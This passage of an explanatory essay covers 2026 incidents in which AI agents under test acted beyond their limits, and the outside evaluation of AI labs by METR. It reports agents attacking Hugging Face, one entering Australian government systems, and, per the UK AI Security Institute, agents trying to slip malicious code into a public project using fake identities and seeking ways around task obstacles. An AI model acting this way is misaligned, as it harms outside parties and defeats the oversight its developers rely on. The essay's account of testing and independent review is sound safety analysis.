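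The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realized on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI took longer to trace this attack by models it was testing than to notice GPT-4o's flattery in public use. After further tests, it concluded that the safeguards on its publicly released models would have prevented the attack. Testers often switch off such safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a model may be more dangerous during testing than after release.

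In another incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research health spending gained access to an Australian government website and three other government systems, according to UA.News. Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to report it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took real unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. The institute judged that some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as set, and that some agents had looked for ways around the obstacle.

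These incidents are a reason to isolate a model properly, or to stop running it until the company can. They do not strengthen the case for early release, because a company usually keeps testing and training a model after releasing it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and restarted a large training run on 28 August under new security requirements. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after another incident. According to Bloomberg, it had resumed by November, after cutting the models off from the internet.

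A company developing an AI agent has to decide not only whether to release the model or wait, as a commander does with a new weapon, but also whether it is safe enough to test. During a trial, an agent could get out of its test environment and damage another company's property. Test boards for tanks and rifles rarely had to consider this risk, because a faulty rifle could injure the soldier testing it but could not leave the range.

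### What outside reviewers may see and publish

The companies judge their own models, so it matters how much outsiders can check. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they used AI agents internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

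In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of the evaluator METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

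| Evaluators at Anthropic | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First level, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Material for one narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second level | More information | Their findings, with redactions they may dispute in public |
| Third level, so far only METR | Nearly what Anthropic's risk staff see, but not customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture | Their findings, with redactions they may dispute in public |

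None of these levels includes the power to stop a release, so METR is in much the same position as the Pentagon test office after an early fielding. The difference is that the test office has access by law, while METR has it because Anthropic agreed.

The right to publish has already been useful. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

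A second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how redactions can limit that right. It covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and a faster race could itself be dangerous, but readers have to take METR's word for conclusions they cannot check. In the spring exercise with four companies, by contrast, METR reported that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified.

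METR's access still allowed it to correct a misleading impression. In its public report for August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. This was accurate, but only people who had seen the private version could tell how close the figure was to two. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

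Two other limits are the number of evaluators and who chooses them. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell objected that banks get whole teams. His industry sells security reviews, but the workload he describes is real. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, whereas regulators choose a bank's examiners. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks.

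On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor could not use it to obtain a document, publish a finding or delay a model. A company can also drop a pledge, as Anthropic did in February. A state law, such as Illinois bill SB 315 if enacted, would be harder to abandon, but auditors could use it to stop a release only if legislators gave them that power.
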